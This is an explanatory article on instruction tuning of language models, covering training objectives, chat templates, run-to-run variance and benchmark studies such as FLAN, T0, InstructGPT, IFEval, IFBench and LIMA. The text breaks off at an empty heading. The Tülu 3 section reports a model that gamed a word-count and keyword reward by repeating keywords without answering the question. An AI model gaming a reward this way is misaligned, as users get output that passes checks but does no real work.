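# Instruction tuning: from next-word prediction to following instructions, and why its results vary from run to run

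## What instruction tuning is and where chance enters it

In instruction tuning, developers take a large language model that has learned to continue ordinary text and train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that it does what a user asks instead of continuing the user's text. Several research groups published versions of the technique in 2021. In January 2022, OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* that models trained partly in this way had become the default in its commercial service. Almost every chatbot since then has gone through similar training.

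The results of instruction tuning depend partly on chance. Two teams can follow the same recipe and get models that behave differently, and a single model can do well on a request but badly on a paraphrase of it. Published estimates of how much this variation matters disagree, in part because researchers have used the same few terms for different measurements.

### From continuing text to answering

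A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that may be a whole word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. During training, the model receives the beginning of a real passage, and the training program checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The program then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. A model trained only in this way, on ordinary text, is called a base model.

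A base model continues a request as if it were the start of a document. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake". This is a sensible prediction. Training text may contain lists of questions, as Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, and in such a list the most likely thing after one question is another. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3, its base model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution.

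A user can often still get the recipe from the base model by phrasing the request as the start of a document. In Patel's example, a user who wants a 1,000-word essay types an opening line that introduces the essay and its subject, instead of asking the model to write one. Instruction tuning makes this rephrasing unnecessary. The same difference between base and tuned models appears in a model newer than GPT-3. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) ran the base and instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3-3B, a small open model, and found that the base version continued the instruction as text while the tuned version responded to it.

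### The training objective

According to *Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), each item in an instruction-tuning dataset has up to three parts: an instruction, an optional input such as an article to summarise, and the desired output. Researchers make some datasets by converting older collections of labelled examples with templates such as "Is the sentiment of this sentence positive or negative?" For others, people write the responses or a stronger model generates them. The LIMA dataset has about 1,000 pairs, OpenAI's annotators wrote roughly 13,000 demonstrations for its first instruction-following models, and modern developers often use millions.

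Write x for the instruction with its input, and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the T tokens of the reference response. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is then

L = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Here p(y₂ | x, y₁) is the probability that the model gives to the second response token after reading the instruction and the first response token, and "log" is the natural logarithm. This quantity is called the negative log-likelihood of the response given the instruction, here averaged over tokens. The logarithm is used for convenience, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and such products become unmanageably small. Patel computes that nine tokens with a probability of 1 in 32,000 each give a product of around 10⁻⁴¹. Logarithms turn the product into a sum of ordinary-sized numbers.

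In an invented example, a response has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 before tuning. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, so the mean loss is about 0.84. After training, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.95. The negative logarithms fall to 0.11, 0.36 and 0.05, and the mean loss to about 0.17. The probability of the complete response rises from 0.08 to about 0.60. Most of the improvement comes from the second token, which had the lowest probability before tuning.

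Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but the data now consist of instructions followed by responses. Pretraining computes the loss on every token, while instruction tuning normally computes it only on the response tokens, with the instruction serving as context. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the outputs a model should give. It uses many instruction-response pairs so that the model learns to follow instructions it has not seen. When the examples all come from a single task, often with one fixed instruction, the usual term is task-specific fine-tuning.

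*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues for leaving instruction tokens out of the loss because they waste training signal and the model may memorise prompts. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, proposes counting them too, and found this most useful when long instructions go with short outputs or when training examples are few. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave instruction and response tokens separate weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and tested the combinations on five models and three datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the conventional loss, which counts only response tokens, was never the best in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average.

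That average needs some care because chance affects it, as it does results throughout this literature. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, which comes to 35 weightings for each pairing, with one training run per weighting. They compared the best of those 35 runs with a single conventional run, so luck is bound to account for some of the best run's advantage. The 20% gain they found for Mistral-7B on one dataset is hard to attribute to luck alone, but the gains of around half a percent in three of the pairings could easily be due entirely to luck. They also found that a moderate weight on response tokens made models more robust to small changes in the prompt, so the choice of loss may affect how much a prompt's wording matters.

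### Chat templates and LoRA

If a user types only "alligator and crocodile" into a chatbot, the reply will compare the two animals. Patel uses this case to show that training on questions followed by answers cannot fully explain how chatbots respond, since the user hasn't asked a question. The rest of the explanation is the chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model. If every training example has a user label before the instruction and a model label before the response, the model learns to respond to whatever text is between the labels.

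Developers add new tokens to the vocabulary to serve as labels, because a user may type ordinary words but cannot produce these tokens by typing. The template that Hewitt and colleagues use has a marker for the start of the text, a user label, the instruction, an assistant label, the response and a marker for the end. The training program uses the assistant label to find where to start counting the loss, and the model learns when to stop by learning to predict the end marker. The wording of the labels seems to matter little, since Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with arbitrary letters and reached the same conclusions. Using the same template in training and afterwards matters more, because an evaluator who uses a different one changes the prompt even if the instruction is identical.

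Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, which is expensive. Many researchers instead use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can represent the change as the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which together have 65,536 numbers. After training, researchers can merge the product into the original matrix or keep it separate as an adapter that they can swap for others. Because LoRA is cheaper, a university group can afford to repeat a training run ten or twenty times. LoRA also adds some randomness that full fine-tuning mostly lacks, because at least one of each pair of new matrices normally starts from random values.

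### What comes before and after

A released chatbot has usually been through more than instruction tuning. In OpenAI's 2022 procedure, annotators wrote demonstrations, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Annotators then ranked alternative outputs, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, to push the language model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Direct preference optimisation, a later and simpler method, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. The order of the stages has stayed much the same. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) lists pretraining, sometimes a middle stage, instruction tuning and then preference tuning, and uses "instruct" for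 any model that has had post-training. A comparison between a base model and its published "instruct" version may therefore measure the combined effect of several stages.

The boundary between pretraining and instruction tuning has become blurred. Developers often insert a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that its data often include text in instruction format. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data in midtraining. Even a small share can have a large effect. For the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), researchers finished pretraining one partly trained model twice, once on natural text alone and once with 7% instruction data. The second version scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering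 57 subjects.

Some developers have gone well beyond 7%. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned entire pretraining collections into instructions and answers, about 300 billion tokens in the larger case. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers now midtrain coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 on hundreds of billions of tokens of long texts meant to prepare them for work as agents. A model labeled "base" may therefore have been trained on many instructions already, and an experiment that starts from such a model will understate what instruction tuning does to one that has not. To address this, Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an open model whose developers had not intentionally included instruction data in its pretraining.

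### "More controllable and predictable"

In the standard description, instruction tuning "bridges the gap" between next-word prediction and the user's wish to have instructions followed. The phrase comes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, first posted in August 2023 and revised until December 2024. They add that tuned models are more controllable and predictable than standard ones because instructions constrain the output, which lets people intervene in what the model does. They also report criticisms that tuning helps only on tasks well represented in the training data, and that models pick up surface patterns, such as the format of an answer, without learning the task.

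Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, repeat the description in nearly the same words and refer the reader to Zhang and colleagues for more, so the two surveys are not independent evidence. Pecher and colleagues add that because instruction tuning combines fine-tuning with prompting, they argue, it also combines the sensitivity of both to chance: the wording of the instructions, the choice and order of training examples, and how the optimisation happens to run.

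Controllability and predictability are different properties. A model is controllable to the extent that changing the instruction produces the corresponding change in the output, such as an answer in French when the user asks for French. It is predictable to the extent that someone who knows the instruction and how the developers made the model can tell in advance what the output will be like. A model that refuses every request is predictable but not controllable at all. Zhang and colleagues' argument that instructions constrain outputs is mainly an argument for controllability. Whether predictability follows depends on what is allowed to vary.

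### Three kinds of variation

A tuned model can give two different recipes when someone asks it for a tiramisu recipe twice, because the software samples, drawing each token at random from the model's distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, by raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. Because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, one unusual choice early on can change the rest of the answer. Greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, removes this variation, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between machines.

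Even with greedy decoding, a model's performance can depend on how an instruction is worded. "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and "How do I make tiramisu?" are different inputs, and the same model with the same settings may handle one better than the other. Instruction sensitivity is the spread of a single trained model's scores across different wordings of the same instruction.

If the developers go back to the base model and repeat the training with the same data and settings but a different random seed, they get a second model with different weights. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, and it fixes the order of the data and any random starting weights. The second model's answers may also differ from the first's, even to an identical prompt under greedy decoding. The spread of results over such repetitions is the run-to-run variance. Someone who uses a single released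 model never encounters it, but it matters to anyone who judges a training recipe by the models it produced, for instance to claim that one dataset is better than another.

People often confuse these three kinds of variation and assume that a remedy for one will fix them all. Getting the same answer from a model ten times in a row at low temperature doesn't show how it would respond to a paraphrase, let alone how a retrained copy would respond. Error bars can cause the same confusion. Hewitt and colleagues report standard deviations over five training runs in their experiments on training with responses alone, but elsewhere the plus-or-minus sign may refer to variation from repeated sampling or from the limited number of test questions. Instruction tuning could also reduce one kind of variation and leave another unchanged. For example, training on many phrasings could make a model more consistent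 across wordings without making two training runs any more alike.

### The randomness factors

Pecher and colleagues use "randomness factor" to mean a choice that training or prompting leaves to chance. They collected these factors from papers that used different names for them. The table lists the factors and shows where each one enters instruction tuning. In-context learning, which appears twice in the table, means putting worked examples in a model's prompt without changing its weights.

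| Randomness factor | What chance settles | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Label selection | Which examples, out of a larger pool, people annotate | Building the dataset |
| Data split | Which examples go into training, validation and test sets | Before training, and again in scoring |
| Task choice | Which tasks the training mixture covers | Building the dataset |
| Data choice | Which examples the model receives | The training set; the worked examples in in-context learning |
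| Order of data | The sequence of those examples | The training batches; the order of worked examples in in-context learning |
| Noise | Small disturbances added to examples | The training data or the prompt |
| Prompt format | Synonyms, filler words and similar details | The instructions in the training set; the user's prompt |
| Parameter initialisation | Starting values of weights with no earlier training | The start of training, for LoRA matrices and new template tokens |
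| Model randomness | Random operations inside the network, such as switching off some units at each step | During training |
| Approach-specific choices | For example the sampling strategy or the number of iterations | During training |
| Implementation | Rounding and parallel scheduling in software and hardware | Training and use |

Their list also includes the random seed, usually as a combination of parameter initialisation and data order. They include more systematic choices, such as the number of examples and the training settings, as edge cases. The list has no separate entry for drawing different answers from a finished model.

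The seed controls different things in different kinds of fine-tuning. In older, task-specific fine-tuning, researchers typically replaced a model's last layer or added a new one, and the seed set that layer's random initial weights. Full instruction tuning keeps the layer that predicts tokens, so there is little to initialise apart from any new template tokens, and a new seed mainly reshuffles the data. Estimates of seed effects from task-specific fine-tuning may therefore not apply to instruction tuning. The factors also interact, because selecting different training examples necessarily changes their order.

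Pecher and colleagues cite in-context learning results in which reordering the worked examples took a model from state-of-the-art predictions to random guessing, and benchmark comparisons in which a different seed changed the ranking of the models. Of the 415 papers their survey covers, published up to July 2024, 254 only recognise the problem, typically by noting that training is unstable and averaging over several runs. The other 161 investigate the effects, look for their causes or try to reduce them.

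Most of that closer work is not about instruction tuning. Of the 161 papers, 96 deal with in-context learning, 35 with fine-tuning of language models, and 10 with LoRA and other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. Another 17 fall under "prompt-based learning", where Pecher and colleagues place instruction tuning. Their search also required the words "few shot" or "meta learning", and they focus mainly on methods that work with up to about 50 labelled examples per class. The prompt-based learning they describe is largely classification, where the model outputs a word such as "good" that stands for a label. A chatbot trained on 50,000 instructions to write whole paragraphs uses far more training data and produces a different kind of output. The same factors apply to it, but the size of their effects has to be measured in experiments on instruction-tuned models.

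## Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning

The simplest way to find out what instruction tuning does is to test a model before and after tuning. Three studies that appeared between September 2021 and March 2022 established this method. Two measured accuracy on standard language tasks, and the third measured which outputs people preferred.

### FLAN and the held-out tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion weights, and named the result FLAN. They wrote ten instruction templates for each of 62 existing datasets. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive.

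A model tuned on one translation dataset will probably do better on another, but that would show little about whether it can follow instructions in general. Wei and colleagues therefore sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they tuned a fresh copy of LaMDA-PT on data that excluded that cluster. When testing natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they also excluded paraphrase data because the two tasks are so similar. FLAN is thus a set of models, one for each cluster tested.

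FLAN beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompt). That count uses the prompt template that did best on a separate set of labelled examples, and the choice of template could matter a great deal. On CB, an inference dataset with only 56 test items, the chosen template scored 83.9%, while the average across templates was 64.1%.

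LaMDA-PT is the fairer comparison because it shares FLAN's pretraining. The translation scores in the table below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages correct. FLAN's scores are averages over templates.

| Test | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 |
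| German to English | 20.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |
| English to Romanian | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 76.9 | 83.3 | 94.1 |

With five or ten examples in its prompt, LaMDA-PT translated into French and answered trivia questions about as well as FLAN did with none. LaMDA-PT already had these abilities, and tuning let people use them without giving examples. This doesn't explain every result, though. Examples worked better than tuning for Romanian translation, and tuning worked better for film reviews, where only one example fitted into the prompt.

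LaMDA-PT's "before" scores would have been far lower if it had received the same instructions as FLAN. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". It scored close to zero with such prompts on most tasks that required writing text, so Wei and colleagues gave it prompts in GPT-3's style, which imitate the start of a document.

Tuning helped little on tasks that were already next-word prediction. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, most of which ask for the best ending to an unfinished text. Wei and colleagues also tuned versions with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion weights, and the three smallest did worse on held-out tasks after tuning. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks had used up the small models' capacity.

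Wei and colleagues tested whether the instructions themselves helped FLAN or practice on many tasks was enough. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", and then tested it with ordinary instructions. It averaged 37.3 over four held-out task clusters, compared with 55.2 for FLAN. The gap was largest for answering questions from memory, where it scored 25.5 to FLAN's 56.6, and smallest for inference, where it scored 50.5 to FLAN's 56.2.

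The model tuned on bare inputs and outputs faced a kind of prompt in the test that it had not seen in tuning, which may have lowered its score. A second variant largely avoids this problem. It was tuned on inputs labelled with the names of the task and dataset, and it averaged only 47.0 even when the test used the same labels, so plain-language instructions did help. Yet the model tuned on bare inputs and outputs still reached 15.0 BLEU in translation when given instructions in words, which suggests that it had learned to follow instructions to some extent without training on any.

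### T0 and the number of prompts

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, in much the same way. They held out four types of task from the training of a single model. They invited the research community to write the prompts and encouraged contributors to be creative. In one prompt, the user poses as an administrator of the website Quora and asks whether to merge two questions. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger.

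Their more lasting contribution was to test each dataset with every suitable prompt they had. They reported the median score and used the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, to measure instruction sensitivity. They then separately varied the number of prompts per training dataset and the number of training datasets.

| Change in the training data | Median rose on | Spread narrowed on |
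|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5.7 prompts per dataset, on average | 8 of 11 datasets | 7 of 11 |
| From 5.7 to 8.03 prompts per dataset | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 to 49 training datasets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 to 55 training datasets | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tuning on one prompt per dataset raised scores substantially compared with no tuning, but did not consistently narrow their spread. Sanh and colleagues concluded that more prompts per dataset make a model both better and more robust to wording. The evidence for better performance is stronger than the evidence for robustness. If extra prompts had no effect and the spread on each dataset narrowed or widened by coin toss, it would still narrow on 7 or more of 11 datasets 27% of the time, and on 8 or more 11% of the time. Each condition also had only one trained model.

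A model with a narrow spread across prompts can still perform poorly. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten differently worded prompts for RTE, an inference test with two possible answers. Nine of them had a median accuracy of 53%, roughly chance level, with an interquartile range of only 1.3 points. The spread can also widen as accuracy improves. On one inference benchmark, it widened with more training data because some prompts continued to give poor results while the rest improved.

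The FLAN and T0 studies reached different results on two points. Wei and colleagues, who trained FLAN, found that going from one template per dataset to four or ten made almost no difference, and that tuning hurt models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Sanh and colleagues, who trained T0, saw gains from more prompts, and gains from tuning in a model with 3 billion weights. They suggested two possible reasons for the differences but tested neither. Their prompts were more varied, and their base model had a different architecture and had first learned to fill in missing words.

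### InstructGPT: demonstrations and human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in three steps. Only the first step was fine-tuning on demonstrations, although people often cite InstructGPT as proof of what instruction tuning achieves. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model trained with that step alone, the SFT model, so readers can separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the feedback.

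OpenAI's contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. InstructGPT ranked first, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a prefix of worked examples, and plain GPT-3. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best prefix. At 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, to GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time, and to the SFT model 73% of the time.

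We can roughly estimate how much each training step contributed by assuming that preferences behave like chess ratings, so that odds multiply along a chain of opponents. InstructGPT's odds are 5.7 to 1 against plain GPT-3 and 2.8 to 1 against the SFT model, which implies odds of about 2 to 1 for the SFT model against plain GPT-3, a win rate of 67%. The same calculation gives the SFT model a win rate of only 47% against GPT-3 with the prefix, which contradicts the ranking that puts the SFT model higher. Supervised tuning clearly improved on the raw model, but its advantage over a carefully written prompt is hard to estimate from these figures.

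The table shows automatic test scores for the 175-billion-weight models when given no worked examples of the task. "Feedback" means reinforcement learning on human preferences, and the last column shows a version in which Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into that stage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Feedback | Feedback plus pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both true and informative (TruthfulQA), % | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
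| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, appeared only after training with feedback. Most of the fall in DROP scores was already present in the SFT model, while translation scores fell mainly during training with feedback and largely recovered when pretraining text was added.

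The same paper contains a test of controllability, though Ouyang and colleagues did not present it as one. They gave the models sentence openings of varying toxicity and asked for either a polite, respectful completion or one in maximally biased and offensive language. A classifier then scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. A controllable model should produce very different text under the two instructions. GPT-3 scored 0.233 when asked for respect and 0.285 when asked for offence, a gap of 0.05. The gap was 0.06 for the SFT model and about 0.2 for both feedback versions. On this measure, supervised tuning added almost no control. Feedback added more, which also made the model better at being offensive on request.

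Instruction-tuned models can also differ considerably depending on their tuning data. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN's data and on T0's, and their contractors rated the resulting models about equal to GPT-3 with the prefix and below the SFT model. Classification and question answering make up most of those datasets but only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for.

### Tests with checkable constraints

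People's preferences between responses depend on style, accuracy and length as well as on whether a response follows instructions. To measure instruction following separately, *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts containing instructions that a short program can check. The 25 kinds of instruction include word limits, required keywords and a ban on commas.

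One prompt contains a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, a request for the name, location and year, and the instruction "Use less than 487 words". The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program marks the instruction as followed because the response has fewer than 487 words, and it would do so even if the name were wrong.

The prompt-level score gives credit only if a response meets every constraint in the prompt, while the instruction-level score counts each constraint separately. A response that meets two of three constraints gets zero at the prompt level and two thirds at the instruction level. Each score has a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after the program removes bold or italic markers, the first line (such as "Sure, here it is:") or the last line. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at the strict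 prompt level and 83.6% at the strict instruction level.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that models with only 2 billion weights score above 80% on IFEval, and that some developers build training data from its 25 kinds of constraint. The paper introduces a second benchmark, IFBench, with 58 new constraints. One requires a response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. Leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

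Pyatkin and colleagues also traced the open model Tülu 3 (8 billion weights) through its training. The stages after SFT are direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each output and rewards the correct ones. The last row shows their own variant, which they made by training the DPO model with rewards for meeting constraints. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's chat answers, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

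| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| After reinforcement learning (final release) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO model with reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

There is no row for the base model because Pyatkin and colleagues could not score base models without a chat template. The IFEval and IFBench scores therefore show how much later training stages add to instruction tuning, but not how much instruction tuning itself adds. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a score near 27% a margin of error of about 5 points either way. The rise from 25.5 to 28.9 could be due to chance, but the jump to 44.6 is too large to plausibly come from the choice of prompts.

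A model can score high on instruction-following benchmarks without any instruction tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues applied their reinforcement learning directly to the base model Llama 3.1 8B, with a template that encouraged it to reason first, and it reached 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. The same training brought another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 87.8 and 53.7. That model kept to word limits but was nearly useless as an assistant, scoring 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.3 on GSM8K.

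*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published their data and intermediate checkpoints. The Think models, which write out their reasoning before answering, go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the developers saw gains at each stage. After the final stage, the largest model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, compared with 85.8 and 36.4 for its predecessor, OLMo 2 Instruct 32B.

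Results for other models in the same comparison show that scores on IFEval, the older test, are a poor guide to how well a model follows constraints that are new to it, such as an unusual format. Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 3 VL 32B Think and K2-V2 Instruct 70B all scored between 85.3 and 85.5 on IFEval, but they scored 31.3, 55.1 and 57.7 respectively on IFBench.

Most tests of this kind are still centred on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), although versions exist for French, Japanese and Spanish. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that small, carefully selected training sets improved knowledge and answer quality but led to lower IFEval scores than the full data. The paper attributes the lower scores to the smaller sets containing fewer kinds of instruction. LIMA's 1,000 pairs may therefore be enough for some purposes but too few for doing well on IFEval.

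### What becomes predictable, and the cost

Instruction tuning makes a model more predictable, most plainly because the tuned model attempts the task. FLAN's translations and InstructGPT's preference scores both reflect this. The output also keeps more closely to what the user supplied. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also met explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, more often than GPT-3.

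Following instructions also includes stopping once the question is answered, but the evidence on this consists mostly of examples. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 answered, then wrote another question and answered that too. InstructGPT gave one answer and stopped. In the automatic tests, they avoided the problem by cutting every model's output at the first line break, so those scores cannot show how often a model would have kept going.

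Tuning can also concentrate a model's probability on fewer outputs, which makes repeated samples more alike. Ouyang and colleagues measured this on pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a sentence about a mechanic in which "he" or "she" had finished a repair. They used entropy, which is 1 bit when the model gives both sentences equal probability and 0 when it gives one all the probability. The average fell from 0.74 bits in GPT-3 to 0.50 in the SFT model. This drop is not an improvement, because nothing in the sentences indicates which pronoun is correct. The average was back at 0.74 in the later version trained with feedback and pretraining text.

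A model that reliably attempts the task it is given will do so even when the task rests on a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and listed theories to explain it. It also hedged when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, replying that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility. They chose these prompts to illustrate faults, so the examples don't show how common the faults are.

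Training hard on constraints can make a model's answers worse in other ways. In the table for Tülu 3, the version with the best constraint scores scored more than a third lower on AlpacaEval 2 than the DPO model. Pyatkin and colleagues show an extreme case, in which the prompt poses a problem about pricing flowers and asks for at least 972 words and several keywords. The model repeated the keywords over and over and never addressed the problem. When they added a second reward for answering the question, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30.

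Models can also learn constraints narrowly. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on one range of values, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested them on another, such as 1 to 20. These models consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

### What two checkpoints leave open

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed between two models. FLAN and LaMDA-PT differ in their weights, but Wei and colleagues also prompted them differently. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used one SFT model in the comparisons, trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, and started the feedback stage from another, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The differences between columns in the InstructGPT table therefore only approximate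 what feedback added.

The "before" model may also have already been trained on some instruction data, as many recent base models have. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining to prepare it for later stages.

Developers usually select the "after" model from several candidates. Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT model by its score from the reward model, and their final models by human ratings. For Olmo 3, the developers ran each post-training stage several times with different learning rates and other settings, and at some points averaged the weights of separate runs. This is sensible engineering, but the score of the best of several attempts is a poor guide to what the next attempt will produce.

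The error bars in the founding studies describe models that had already been trained, so none of them measures how much results vary between training runs. FLAN's plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations across templates, T0's ranges are spreads across prompts, and InstructGPT's intervals for human preferences reflect the limited number of ratings. A large enough effect hardly needs a repeat. For example, no one would expect a second training run of FLAN to fall from 32.9 BLEU in French back to 11.2. Repeats matter more for T0's narrower spread and the last few points of Tülu 3's scores, because nobody knows how much those numbers would change if the same recipe were run again.

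The main reason for the lack of repeated runs is the computation they require. Each FLAN model took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores, and Wei and colleagues needed a separate model for every task cluster. Ouyang and colleagues used three random seeds, but only for their reward models and a policy with 1.3 billion weights. At 175 billion weights, they had enough computing power to try only two learning rates.

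## Experiments that remove part of the training

To find out which parts of instruction tuning matter, researchers have removed most of the examples, the instructions, the variety of tasks, or the training itself. In nearly every case, the models still followed instructions to some extent.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed most of the instruction data, tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on only 1,000 examples and no human feedback. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The prompts varied, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

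The experiment tested the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen it should use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties, so the 58% for Bard combines LIMA's wins with ties, and workers preferred Bard in the other 42% of comparisons. Workers tended to prefer LIMA to Alpaca 65B, which is a more informative comparison because Alpaca had the same base model and 52,000 training examples. One weakness is that the team wrote 230 of the test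 prompts themselves. They acknowledge that the writers of the training and test prompts had contact with each other, which gave the two sets some shared assumptions.

When Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-weight model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, ChatGPT's grades for its helpfulness stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

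Adding a few examples of a new kind made a large difference. LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After the team added 30 dialogues and retrained from the base model, it failed in 1 of 46 turns. Six examples with prescribed structures were enough for the model to write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

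### Stripped, missing and unreadable instructions

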